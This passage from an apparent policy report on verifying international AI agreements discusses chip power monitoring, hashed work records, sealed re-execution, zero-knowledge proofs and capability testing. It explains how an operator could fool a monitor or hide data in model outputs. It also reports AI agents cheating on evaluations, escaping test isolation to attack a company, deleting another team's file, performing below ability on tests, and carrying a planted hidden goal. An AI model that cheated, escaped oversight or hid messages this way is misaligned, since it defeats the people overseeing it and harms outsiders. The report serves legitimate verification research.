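Other mistakes are harder to notice. In one test, the program learned only from recordings of text generation, but Kimpson set the threshold using recordings of the idle chip as well. The program scored the idle recordings as very unusual, so a threshold high enough to let most of them through also let hidden training through. The monitor missed all 188 episodes of hidden training and raised no alarm during declared work, so an inspector would have seen the same results as from a compliant operator.

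A dishonest operator could cause the same failure on purpose by training while the inspector is making the recordings. If training makes up about 5% of the recordings that set the threshold, the threshold rises far enough to hide the best-disguised run. Inspectors therefore have to witness the recordings and be sure what the chip is doing during them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that they review the operator's code while they take the measurements. The signature check would then require access to the code at the start, but not continuous access.

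One visit is unlikely to be enough. When Kimpson used a reference from a single day, the method flagged 29% of honest text generation on other days. A company that introduced new models every few weeks would also need new recordings for each one. Kimpson did not test how the work grows when an operator declares many models.

Inspectors also need to test a monitor that raises no alarm, which they can do by running known training on the chip and checking whether the monitor flags it. In Kimpson's experiments, a working monitor flagged all of this control training, while the one that had missed every hidden episode flagged only 0.17% of it. But a damaged monitor may still catch ordinary training, which is easy to recognise, while missing a disguised run. The control training therefore has to be as hard to recognise as the training inspectors are worried about, so inspectors who use a signature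 check still need examples of disguised training.

### What an alarm means

An alarm from the signature check means only that the chip did something not in the reference recordings. The alarm went off almost continuously during ordinary scientific calculations that Kimpson had left undeclared. It also went off when the chip ran every step of training but discarded the updates, so that no model improved.

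Kimpson therefore recommends treating an alarm as a reason to ask questions rather than a finding of guilt. The operator may have made a mistake or had to change its work at short notice. Nuclear inspectors treat anomalies in the same way, much as the IAEA did with the 83.7% particles at Fordow. Running a classifier alongside the check could help inspectors decide which alarms to pursue first. In the same experiments, the classifier did not flag the scientific calculations.

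The monitor could raise too many false alarms for inspectors to investigate. It raised one in 8.8 hours of declared work on one chip, and at that rate 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 an hour. Even this rate is uncertain, because the chip was idle for most of those hours and generated text for less than half an hour. Since a large training run needs thousands of chips, inspectors could perhaps ignore isolated alarms and respond only when many chips raise alarms at the same time. Kimpson tested only one chip, so how well this would work is unknown.

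### What power measurements disclose

Rahman and Tajdari describe their readings as privacy-preserving because they contain no weights, code or training data. But the readings still show how busy each chip is and how much memory it uses. A competitor could learn from them how efficiently the operator runs its data centre, and perhaps roughly how large its models are.

Faster measurements can disclose more. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have recovered features of a model's design from fine-grained physical signals. Weights appear much safer. The paper found that recovering a complete model's exact weights under realistic conditions remains an open problem, even for models much smaller than those at the frontier. An operator would still have to consider that methods may improve and that an inspectorate might keep its recordings for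 years.

A slow meter on the building would protect the operator's secrets much better. It takes two readings a second, five million times fewer than Gargiulo and Kulp's probe, and measures the combined power of thousands of chips. It would still reveal when a large run started and stopped, and the length of the training cycle. That length depends on the model's size, the amount of data in each batch and the network between the chips, so it would give a competitor a hint about all three but not enough to determine any of them. The meter's signal is also weaker, and smoothing the power draw can remove it. Inspectors of enrichment plants don't face this trade-off with OLEM, because the shared pipe where it discloses least is also where its signal is strongest.

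Inspectors could also keep the faster probe and process its readings on site. Kimpson's program reduces each five-second recording of about a million readings to 25 numbers, and then to a single score. A sealed device next to the chip could do this, delete the readings and report only whether the score had passed. Deleting the readings would also save storage, because 100,000 chips would produce more than three petabytes (three million gigabytes) of them a day. The operator would have to be sure that the device kept nothing else, and the inspector would have to be sure that nobody had altered it.

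A device that reports only pass or fail makes silent failures harder to find, because a broken monitor and an honest operator both produce steady passes. Inspectors would have to run training regularly as a test and check that the device reports a failure. They would also have little information for investigating a real alarm. As a compromise, the readings could be stored for a few weeks in a container sealed by both sides, like the photograph albums at enrichment plants, and opened only after an alarm. The operator would then risk disclosing a few minutes of detailed readings from the chips that triggered it, instead of a continuous record of everything it runs.

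## Checking recorded AI work without releasing weights or code

A meter on a power cable can show that a chip has departed from its declared kind of work, but not that a declared job used the declared model or gave the declared result. An inspector could check both by running the job again, and the energy the job used would also help the inspector account more precisely for the data centre's computation. But running it again requires the model's weights, the code and the data, which the operator most wants to protect. Several research groups therefore want operators to record their work in a form that reveals nothing, and to open only a few randomly chosen items inside a sealed facility.

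### Committing to a record without showing it

The record consists of hashes. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number, often 32 bytes long. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to recover a file from its hash or to find a second file with the same hash. An operator that hands over a hash therefore commits to the file's exact contents without showing them.

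*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes how rival states could use this. While the data centre runs, network taps (devices that copy whatever passes through a cable) capture evidence of its work and hash it. The inspector receives the hashes, and the operator keeps the originals. Later the inspector picks some hashes at random, and the operator must put the matching originals into the sealed facility.

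Computers in the facility hash the originals again to confirm that nobody has altered them. They then run the declared model on the recorded input and compare the result with the recorded output. Only a statement in an agreed format leaves the facility, and it could be as short as "pass" or "fail".

Like the mailbox at an enrichment plant, the hashes prevent the operator from changing its record after learning which items the inspector wants. An operator that cannot produce a matching original also fails the check.

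### How many records to check

The arithmetic is the same as in Shavit's plan to inspect a sample of chips. If 1% of the records are false, the chance that a single random check misses is 0.99, and the chance that 299 checks all miss is 0.99^299, or just under 5%. So 299 checks give a 95% chance of catching the operator. The number of checks needed is practically the same whether the operator has a million records or a trillion.

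If the operator of the example data centre invented inference records to hide a year-long training run of 10^26 operations, about 4% of all records would be false, and 74 checks would be enough.

These figures hold only if the check never makes a mistake. If it caught only nine out of ten false records, the inspector would need 332 checks instead of 299. If it wrongly failed one honest record in 1,000, an honest operator would have a 26% chance of failing at least one of 299 checks.

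Sampling also works badly against rare violations. If one record in a million is false, an inspector would need about three million checks to have a 95% chance of finding a false one. The method therefore suits a limit on large-scale training better than a ban on a use that might occur only a few times a year.

A bigger gap is that sampling tests only what is in the record. An operator who trained a model and recorded nothing about it would pass every check, so the inspector needs some assurance that the record is complete.

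### Recording everything that enters and leaves

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes getting this assurance at the boundary of the data centre. Every cable to the outside would pass through a gateway that hashes the traffic. The gateway would not stop a hidden training run inside, but the operator could use the finished model elsewhere only by sending it out through the gateway. If the inspector later picked that traffic for checking, the operator would have to show which declared work had produced it.

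The operator may fear that such a gateway leaks secrets to the inspector, and the inspector may fear that the operator has tampered with it. A processor that both sides trusted would solve this, but Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey of ways to check chips for sabotage, which concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary.

Their design instead uses optical splitters, simple components that divide the light in a fibre into two identical signals. The inspector's processor computes the hashes, and a splitter gives the operator a copy of everything sent to the inspector. The operator can recompute the hashes and confirm that nothing else is on the fibre. The operator's equipment then passes the hashes on at regular intervals, so the inspector's processor cannot signal through their timing. A second splitter lets the inspector confirm that this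 equipment has not changed the hashes.

The operator could also hide messages in details of the traffic that normally don't matter, such as the choice of a port number or the exact moment a packet leaves. The gateway therefore overwrites these details with random numbers and releases packets on a fixed schedule. To keep either side from choosing the random numbers alone, each side's device commits to a number, both then reveal their numbers, and the gateway combines the two.

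A hash does not hide the contents of a very short message. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and a model may have a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens. If each hash covered one token in a predictable format, the inspector could hash all 200,000 possibilities and see which one matched. Cankaya and colleagues suggest putting at least ten tokens in each message, or hashing many messages together. Very large groups would take more work to check, because if one hash covered a month of traffic, checking it would mean repeating a month's work.

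Storage looks affordable. For 100,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, the operator would have to store at most 1,260 petabytes a year, on hard disks costing about €22.5 million. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this is less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre, and packing the data better could reduce it by orders of magnitude.

The most serious leak is through the model's answers. A language model usually picks each token partly at random, so an operator could steer the choices to spell out a hidden message. Rerunning the model with the same random numbers exposes most of this steering, but the check has to tolerate small numerical differences, which leaves room for about 0.1 hidden bits per token. With 200,000 chips at full capacity, that adds up to 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This worst case assumes the operator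 controls every answer. An operator who faked hardware failures to send signals could transmit only about 1,000 bits a day.

Nobody has built the gateway yet. Its main parts exist, and the German stock exchange already uses similar taps to record trading. The team's software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second. The team expects a few engineers could build a demonstration in a few months. They leave the re-execution to others and assume that guards and sensors would detect data leaving the building any other way, such as by radio.

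### Why honest results may not match

Computers round numbers after each operation, so the order of the operations can affect the result. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it starts with 1.00, rounding removes each small number and the total stays at 1.00. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01.

AI chips split long sums among many circuits, and the order in which they combine the parts depends on the chip, the software and sometimes the timing, so two honest runs of the same job can differ slightly. Any difference changes the hash completely. The inspector can therefore use hashes to confirm what the operator recorded, but can't always use them to compare that record with the re-executed result.

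Operators could make their work exactly repeatable. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) report in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that this slows the training of a model with 7 billion weights on eight chips by 1.6% to 8.2%. The slowdown can be much larger when several chips share the work of a single layer, because the repeatable settings then reduce the speed of communication between them by 64% to 89%.

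The alternative is to accept small differences. The tolerance must be loose enough for honest operators to pass but too tight for a dishonest one to hide changes within it. The right setting depends on the number format. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, found that with a common 16-bit format, the differences produced by honest inference were so large that the check was of little use. With 32-bit numbers, the differences were 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller.

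### Replaying parts of a training run

Each training step starts from the weights that the previous step produced. If the operator commits to copies of the weights at intervals, an inspector can start from any copy, replay the steps up to the next copy and compare the results. One copy of a model with 405 billion weights takes up about 810 gigabytes, so operators would rather not keep one for every step.

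Jin and colleagues built AFTUNE, the system that comes closest to the full procedure of hashing, random selection and private re-execution. It replays the work in secure hardware, a protected part of a processor that hides a program and its data even from the computer's owner. The hardware also signs a statement of which program it ran. Doing all the training there would be slow, and for one small image model it took 31 times as long as normal.

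AFTUNE therefore leaves the training on ordinary AI chips and uses the secure hardware only for checks. It divides the run into blocks small enough to fit in the limited secure memory, for example four of the model's layers over eight steps. Checking one block of a 14-billion-weight model took between 30 and 122 seconds. The customer who asks for the check learns only the result. But Jin and colleagues do not consider attacks on the secure hardware itself, which a rival state would certainly attempt.

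In *OVIG* (2026), Su, Yao and colleagues check training by comparing gradients, the numbers the training software uses to adjust each weight. They first measured how much gradients differ between honest runs on different chips, then set a limit somewhat above that. The checkers replay a stretch of training, calculate gradients from both their own weights and the operator's, and reject the stretch if the two sets differ by more than the limit.

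Su and colleagues compared OVIG with a simple limit on the distance between the weights by acting as a dishonest operator who secretly trains a language model to change its predictions on chosen examples. When each replay covered 2,000 steps, every attack succeeded within the simple limit and none succeeded within OVIG's. In a related test, the manipulation barely affected the model's benchmark scores, so a test of the finished model would probably have missed it. However, OVIG gives a committee of checkers access to the starting model and the training data, and offers no privacy during an audit. To use it on a secret model, the parties would have to put the whole committee's work inside a sealed facility.

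*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a method that requires keeping fewer copies of the weights. The software computes a small fingerprint of the weights at every update and adds it to a signed chain of records. A cheating trainer would have to alter many weights at once to leave the fingerprint unchanged, which makes the change easier to catch by replay. The software replays about 1% of the updates during training. In tests, it caught nearly every attempt to add, remove or replace enough training data to affect the model noticeably.

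The replay runs on the trainer's own computer, so the check works only if the trainer cannot copy or alter a disguised program there. Liu and Sharma call this an engineering assumption. They designed the system to make published research more trustworthy, and in both situations they consider, the checker can see the finished model. An inspector could not see a secret model, and would again need a sealed facility to confirm that the fingerprints belong to that model.

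### Proofs that keep the data hidden

A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need for a sealed facility, because it lets an operator prove a statement about data without revealing the data. The operator commits to the weights, expresses the computation as a very large set of equations, and proves that it knows values that satisfy all of them. The inspector can check the proof in seconds or less.

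Producing the proof is much harder, because the proof has to account for every intermediate value in the computation. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) report in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that one system takes about 13 minutes to prove that a model with 13 billion weights processed 2,048 tokens correctly. Proving one step of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself.

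Proofs of inference are getting faster. Xia and colleagues list a newer commercial system, Attestable, that handles 53 tokens a second for a model with 31 billion weights on one chip. But in September 2026, *Beyond Training* (2026) still rated such proofs as needing research and development, and none of the four vendors it examined offered them.

In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) reduce the time to milliseconds by checking only a few random paths through the model. They tested this method on a language model with 7 billion weights. It can detect that an operator has substituted a very different model, but the values along each path also disclose some information about the real model.

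Training is harder to prove than inference because it has many more steps. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by proving the finished model's performance instead. The developer commits to the weights, an auditor then chooses some texts, and the developer proves how well the model predicts them. For a model with 13 billion weights, proving the main operations took 131 seconds. Such a proof could support a claim about what a model can do, but it would not verify a limit on training because it doesn't show how much computation was used.

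Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose combining the earlier ideas to prove how a model was trained. The developer would commit to its data, starting weights and method, and taps would hash the traffic between its computers. When the inspector picked a step, the developer would re-execute it privately and prove that it matched both the commitments and the taps' hashes. The team estimates that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training, not counting the proofs. Baker's team had cited an estimate that proving everything with existing methods would multiply the normal cost by about 500,000.

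They list thirteen unsolved problems and think a working prototype would take about three years. The design does not yet cover reinforcement learning or models that use only some of their weights for each token, both of which are common at the frontier.

Keeping the code secret is a separate problem. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that proofs of training usually reveal the training procedure, because the inspector has to know what is being proved. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose keeping the model's description private and giving the inspector only a hash of it.

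| Method | What it shows | Added cost | Largest model tested | Whom one must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All training in secure hardware (Jin and colleagues' comparison) | The agreed program did the training | 31 times the normal time | A small image model | The hardware's maker |
| Blocks replayed in secure hardware (Jin and colleagues) | Sampled blocks followed the agreed settings | 11–28% more time | 14 billion weights | The hardware's maker |
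| Gradient comparison (Su and colleagues) | Sampled stretches match the declared training within a tolerance | 14% more computation when checking 5% of the run | 4 billion weights, of which 25 million changed in the cost test | Most members of a committee |
| Training witnesses (Liu and Sharma) | The model comes from the declared data and updates | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | 2 billion weights | A disguised program on the trainer's computer |
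| Zero-knowledge proof of fine-tuning (reported by Xia and colleagues) | One step was correct | About 1,000 times the normal time | 13 billion weights | The cryptography |
| Zero-knowledge proof about a finished model (Liang and colleagues) | The model reaches a score on chosen texts | 131 seconds per audit of 512 tokens | 13 billion weights | The cryptography |
| Sampled zero-knowledge proofs of training (Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues) | Sampled steps match the commitments | Estimated 2–10%, plus the proofs | None | The cryptography and the network taps |

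None of the tests covered the full training of a frontier model. The first three methods in the table add the least to what an inspector could learn from a model's owner, but only if the checks take place somewhere the owner trusts.

### What the sealed facility has to protect

Sending a sealed uranium sample to a laboratory is similar in that the operator commits to its figures before the inspector randomly selects what to check, and the measurement happens away from the production line. But a sample of UF6 does not contain the centrifuge's design, so if a laboratory worker kept some, the operator would lose a little uranium but no technology.

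A sample of AI work may contain the model's weights, because the facility needs them to re-execute even one short answer. Using codes to hide the sample's origin, as the IAEA does to hide which country a swipe came from, would not protect the weights, since a thief could use them without knowing whose they are. Secrecy therefore depends entirely on the sealed facility.

Under the plan in Cankaya's working paper, confidential data could not leave the monitored site, even encrypted, so the AI work would have to be re-run there. The computers used would have no outside connections, and guards and sensors would watch for hidden connections. Each side would distrust any chip made by the other. Several computers from different sources would repeat the work and compare their answers, so that one sabotaged machine could not determine the verdict. This part of the plan is also still a proposal.

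Re-execution shows that a record is true, but someone still has to judge whether the recorded work was allowed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that an AI system trusted by both sides could read the sensitive material and release only its conclusion. It estimates this could be feasible in one to four years, provided the system can resist text written to manipulate it.

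A software bug or a stray cosmic ray can also change a result, so a failed check alone would not prove cheating. Cankaya wants the parties to agree in advance on a series of steps, each disclosing more than the last, that ends by establishing whether the cause was error or malice. The operator would have to accept that even an innocent fault could oblige it to reveal more than the check's verdict.

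## Testing what an AI model does

Inspectors at an enrichment plant can measure the product without examining how the operator ran its cascades. If a cylinder contains uranium enriched to 60% and the declared maximum is 5%, the operator has broken its declaration. An AI inspectorate could try something similar by giving a finished model tasks, scoring its answers and comparing the score with an agreed limit. Researchers call this a black-box test because the inspector uses only the model's inputs and outputs.

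Such a test would avoid one weakness of limits on computation, which governments have to revise whenever better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less computation. But ability has no standard unit, whereas enrichment has a fixed definition, and two good instruments measuring the same uranium will agree to within a few percent. An inspector can measure only how well a model does on particular tasks under particular conditions, and the result can depend heavily on both.

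### The steps of a test

The parties first have to agree on what to test and where to set the limit. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rule that a model must score below a certain number on a specific risk evaluation. They stress that even if inspectors can verify the score, someone still has to show that the rule addresses the danger. Written chemistry questions might test textbook knowledge and miss the practical help that governments worry about. A trial comparing how far novices get with and without the model would test that help more directly, but it would be slower and more expensive.

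*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* sets three conditions for a test between rival states. The inspector must know it is testing the right model, both sides must be able to protect their secrets, and the test must measure what it is meant to measure. According to the paper, the first two are nearly solved in theory for simple tests, but the third will probably require a long scientific effort.

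The order of events matters, as it does with the mailbox at an enrichment plant, because an operator that saw the questions first could train the model to fail them. The operator should commit to the model's weights with a hash before it sees any questions, and the inspector should then draw the questions at random from a private collection.

Next, the inspector tries to get the model's best performance, which researchers call elicitation. This can mean rewording the instructions or giving the model more time, software tools, or many attempts. Commercial models usually refuse to help with weapons, and a refusal counts as a failure even if the model could have answered correctly. To measure ability, the inspector needs a version that the operator has trained not to refuse, which is not exactly the model in use.

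Finally, someone has to score the answers. This is easy if the task is to find a hidden password, and much harder if only an expert can judge whether a laboratory plan would work.

### What a success proves and a failure doesn't

If a model breaks into a well-protected computer during a test, it can break into such computers, however many times it failed before. A model that fails may still have the ability, because the inspector may have given it poor instructions, the wrong tools or too little time. Somebody may discover a better way to use the same model a year later. A model may also perform below its ability during a test.

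Swipe samples have the same asymmetry. Once inspectors have ruled out contamination, one particle of highly enriched uranium proves that a plant produced it, but even a hundred clean swipes can't prove that the plant didn't. Clean swipes are still fairly strong evidence, because enrichment plants leak and even a small leak forms trillions of particles. Nobody knows of a comparable reason to expect a model's abilities to show up in a test. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that, for sufficiently advanced systems, it may be impossible to prove that an inspector has drawn out a model's full ability.

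Repeating a test adds only a little assurance that a model can't do a task. If the model fails 299 times in a row, the inspector can be 95% confident that it succeeds less than 1% of the time, assuming that the attempts are independent. But a success rate of one in 1,000 could still matter to someone who can try thousands of times and recognise a success. The result also applies only to the test conditions, so it gives no assurance about what a user with better tools could get the model to do.

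Inspectors have to check successes too. NIST, the US standards agency, examined records of AI agents attempting 40 computer-security tasks and found three cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5 solved a task with an answer it found online, and one in which OpenAI's o3 did. Britain's AI safety institute later tested five frontier models from OpenAI and Anthropic on similar tasks, and all five tried to get around the rules, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. These false successes resemble the particles that inspectors traced to a neighbouring plant, because the score was real but came from something other than the ability the testers wanted to measure.

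Cheating can also demonstrate an ability other than the one being tested. In July 2026 OpenAI agents in a security test called ExploitGym broke out of their isolated computers and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, looking for ways to deceive the program that scored them. Their scores would have been a poor measure of how well they did the set tasks, but the escape was good evidence that they could break out of such a test. Inspectors who test dangerous abilities therefore need stronger isolation than ExploitGym had, to protect everyone outside the test.

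### One model with very different scores

A model's score can depend heavily on the test setup, as results on ARC-AGI-3 show. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple games with no instructions, so a model has to explore each game, work out the goal and then reach it. Ordinary people can solve all of the games. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% using a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. It scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted that month in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

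ARC Prize, the organisation behind the games, had published a fuller comparison for the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, in September. In the standard setup, the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write down. The adapted setup also keeps its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations so that they still fit. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for six settings of "reasoning effort", which controls how much the model computes before it acts:

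| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Very high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

If an agreement had banned models that score above 80% on this test, GPT-6 Astra would have complied at all six settings of the standard setup and broken the limit at all six settings of the adapted one. An inspector also could not have assumed that more reasoning gives a higher score, because on the standard setup the model scored twice as high with no reasoning as with a little. The twelve runs cost about $359,000 in total, while the IAEA spends roughly $1,000 to take and analyse a swipe.

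ARC Prize uses the standard setup to compare models from different companies on equal terms, and it now publishes both scores. An inspector enforcing a limit instead needs the highest score that anyone could reasonably get from the model, and so should use whichever setup works best, even if that differs between companies.

The operator usually knows best which setup lets a model perform at its best. OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark with the standard setup in July 2026. Later that month, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explained that the model did far better when it could keep its reasoning and condense its conversations. In one game it went from solving no level beyond the first to solving all six. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it avoided company-specific settings to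 keep comparisons fair. OpenAI pointed out the two settings when it wanted a high score, but an operator that has to stay below a limit would have every reason not to mention them.

A model's performance also depends on its tools. In another setup, GPT-6 Astra could write and run its own programs, and it built maps, planners and search tools for individual games. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, since the people it had tested had no such help. The combined performance is what matters to an inspector, because real users will have tools. But a test result can go out of date without any change to the model, because the same weights can do more each time someone writes better software for using them. Inspectors would therefore have to retest models that had already passed, whereas uranium enriched to 4% stays at 4% in its cylinder.

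### Confirming which model took the test

An operator could show inspectors a weak model while using a stronger one. If the model is for sale, inspectors can repeat the test as ordinary customers and check whether the scores match. Ideally, they would use accounts the operator cannot recognise, for the same reason nuclear inspectors make some visits unannounced.

Matching scores are fairly weak evidence, though. If a model scored 60% on 1,000 questions during the official test, chance alone could easily change the same model's score by four percentage points on another 1,000 questions of equal difficulty. A slightly stronger substitute would go unnoticed. With 10,000 questions, the margin shrinks to about 1.4 points. Inspectors can learn more by comparing the answers to each question than by comparing totals, especially if the operator also reveals the probability the model assigned to each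 word. Even so, an operator could train a model further in one forbidden skill and leave its other answers nearly unchanged. Customers also cannot reach a model that the operator uses only internally.

Comparing hashes is a much more precise way for an inspector to check that the weights in the test match those in the data centre. Inspectors could also replay the last part of a declared training run to check that it produced those weights. But a hash can show only whether two files are identical, and developers often change a model after giving it to outside testers and before releasing it. The refusal-free version that inspectors need for some tests would also have a different hash. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore suggests a signed record of every change to a model, which an inspector could use to establish that two versions differ only slightly.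 The parties would have to define "slightly", since a short period of extra training can add a skill.

None of these tests would reveal a second model that the operator never declared. Inspectors would depend on accounting for the chips to find one, and governments would depend on their intelligence services. An unusually capable model might have visible effects on the economy, but a state could use one for cyber operations or AI research with few outward signs.

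### Keeping the questions and the weights apart

In an ordinary black-box test, the inspector sends questions to the operator's computers and receives answers. The operator keeps the weights, but it also sees every question and controls the machine that answers, so it could have a human expert alter the answers or route the questions to another model. In 1981 the planners at Portsmouth rejected a detector cart pushed by the plant's own staff for much the same reason.

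Testing on the operator's computers also reveals the inspector's questions. The operator can then train later models on them, so each question may be useful for only one test. If the test runs on the inspector's computers instead, the questions stay secret, but the operator has to hand over the model's weights.

Secure hardware, the protected part of a processor that Jin and colleagues used to replay training, could keep the operator's weights and the inspector's questions secret. Each side would load its data in encrypted form. Both would approve the test program beforehand, and the hardware would output only the score. It would also hash the weights and the program and sign the result with a key built into the chip, so the inspector could compare the hash with the one from the operator's declared work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated in 2024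 that this way of confirming a model's identity would be ready in one to four years.

Its weak point is the chip, because Nvidia did not design the chip's secure mode to withstand advanced physical attacks, and anyone who extracted the key could sign false results. A sealed facility that both sides guard would rely less on the chip, but the inspector would still have to check that the operator brought the right weights. Rerunning randomly chosen records of the operator's everyday work could help, because only the model that produced those records should reproduce them.

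Inspectors could also rerun part of a test the operator had already done, instead of doing their own. That would confirm that the operator reported its score honestly, but not that it tried hard to get a high one.

### Comparing models' conduct

An agreement might cover what a model tends to do as well as what it can do, such as whether it follows its instructions when breaking them would be easier. Outsiders can measure these tendencies by putting many models in the same situations and counting how often each misbehaves.

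The security company Gray Swan launched a large public example, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in December 2026. It covers 17 sets of tests, and the company keeps the test items private so that developers cannot train on them. In one set, AI agents do ordinary tasks in which they have a chance to cheat. For example, one agent that was asked to free space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Gemini 3.8 Flash ranked last of the 20 models, at 62.8%.

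A difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is too large to be chance, but smaller differences are harder to interpret. Faisal reports that the 25 scenarios take place in only 11 environments and the company repeats each variant five times, so the ranges are wide. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, but its true rate in these scenarios could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%. An inspector enforcing a 5% limit could not tell whether this model complied. More runs would narrow the range, but they would not show how the model behaves in situations that nobody thought to include.

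The ranking also depends on which behavior is tested. Google's newest models cheated more than OpenAI's but were among the best at resisting instructions that an attacker had hidden in the material they were reading. No single score describes how well a model behaves in the way that a single percentage describes how enriched uranium is.

Two other sets measure how often a model's safeguards fail when someone tries to trick it into helping with chemical or biological weapons. For GPT-6.2 Astra, an attempt to get help with biological weapons succeeds 2.9% of the time. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success in 24 tries. In practice, the operator might block the attacker first, or the attacker might learn from each failure. These figures measure the operator's safeguards, not the model's underlying knowledge, which would remain if someone stole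 the weights and removed the safeguards.

Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private tests to AI developers. An inspectorate could not sell services to the companies it inspects. A more basic problem is that tests of conduct may not measure the risk. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody has settled how to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that it is hard to tell whether a developer's training has simply taught its models to do well on the published tests. If it has, an auditor could confirm a good score and still learn little about the risk.

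### What more access would add

In 2024 Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need to examine and modify a model and see how its developer built it, as well as question it. At the time, outside testers could usually only question models.

A 2025 experiment at Anthropic supports the argument. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to identify it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model, failed. The experiment used a single model with a goal the researchers had planted, so the result is better evidence that access helps than of how often such audits would succeed. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*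 (2026), by October 2026 the company was giving staff of the evaluation group METR access like an employee's, to close the gap between what evaluators and the company know.

Each further kind of access answers a different doubt about a black-box test, and each discloses something else:

| Access | What it adds to a black-box test | What the operator discloses |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers only | The starting point | The model's answers |
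| The operator's best settings and tools | A score closer to what users can achieve | How the operator gets the most from its models |
| Fine-tuning | How close the model is to an ability it doesn't yet show | How quickly the model learns, and the weights unless the work is done in secure hardware |
| Internal readings | Hints about how the model reached an answer | Features of the model's design |
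| Training records | Whether the operator trained the model on the test | Data and training methods |

Fine-tuning is the most useful of these for enforcing a limit on ability. If a few hundred examples are enough to raise a model's score from 10% to 80%, most of the ability was probably there already. Such a model is like a stock of uranium enriched to 5%, which is well below the limit but has already had 71% of the separative work needed for weapons. The agreement would have to set how much fine-tuning the inspector may do, because enough of it would create a new ability instead of revealing an existing one.

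Readings of a model's internal activity might show whether it worked out an answer or remembered it, but they are harder to use as proof. The UN Scientific Advisory Board considers current methods inadequate for verification. Training records could settle Cotra's doubt more directly, because an inspector could search them for the test questions or close copies. But the records also contain the data and methods that a developer guards most closely after the weights. Anthropic says it relies on selected evaluators instead of publishing everything partly because some training information is commercially sensitive.

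Secure hardware is best suited to simple tests. Asking a model a list of questions takes one short program, which both sides can read in advance. An inspector who wants to fine-tune the model and use each result to decide what to try next needs many programs, and each could carry information about the weights out of the hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that inspectors could work in a sealed data centre, or leave the tests to a jointly trusted AI system like the one it proposes for judging recorded work. But nobody can yet be sure of testing that AI system thoroughly either.

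### What the answers disclose

Black-box tests protect a model's weights well, but a rival that obtained the answers could copy some of the model's abilities by distillation, training its own model on them. A test of 1,000 tasks, with ten attempts at each and 2,000 tokens per attempt, would produce 20 million tokens of text. That hardly matters if the model is already on sale, since a rival can buy as much output as it likes. But if the model is secret, the test answers might be the only sample a rival could get, and they would show the model at its best on the hardest problems.

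Operators can reduce this by withholding the model's reasoning and releasing only its final answers. The adapted ARC-AGI-3 setup does this by passing GPT-6 Astra's reasoning from one request to the next in a form ARC Prize cannot read. An inspector could accept the same arrangement and still get the higher score, but would find it harder to check whether the model had cheated.

A model's answers can also reveal a little about its weights. In 2024, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, showed that carefully chosen questions could recover the final layer of some commercial models, a very small part of each model. The method relied on the detailed probabilities that the companies supplied with each answer, and OpenAI and Google then restricted what customers could obtain. Giving those probabilities to an inspector, to confirm a model's identity more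 precisely, would partly restore this vulnerability.

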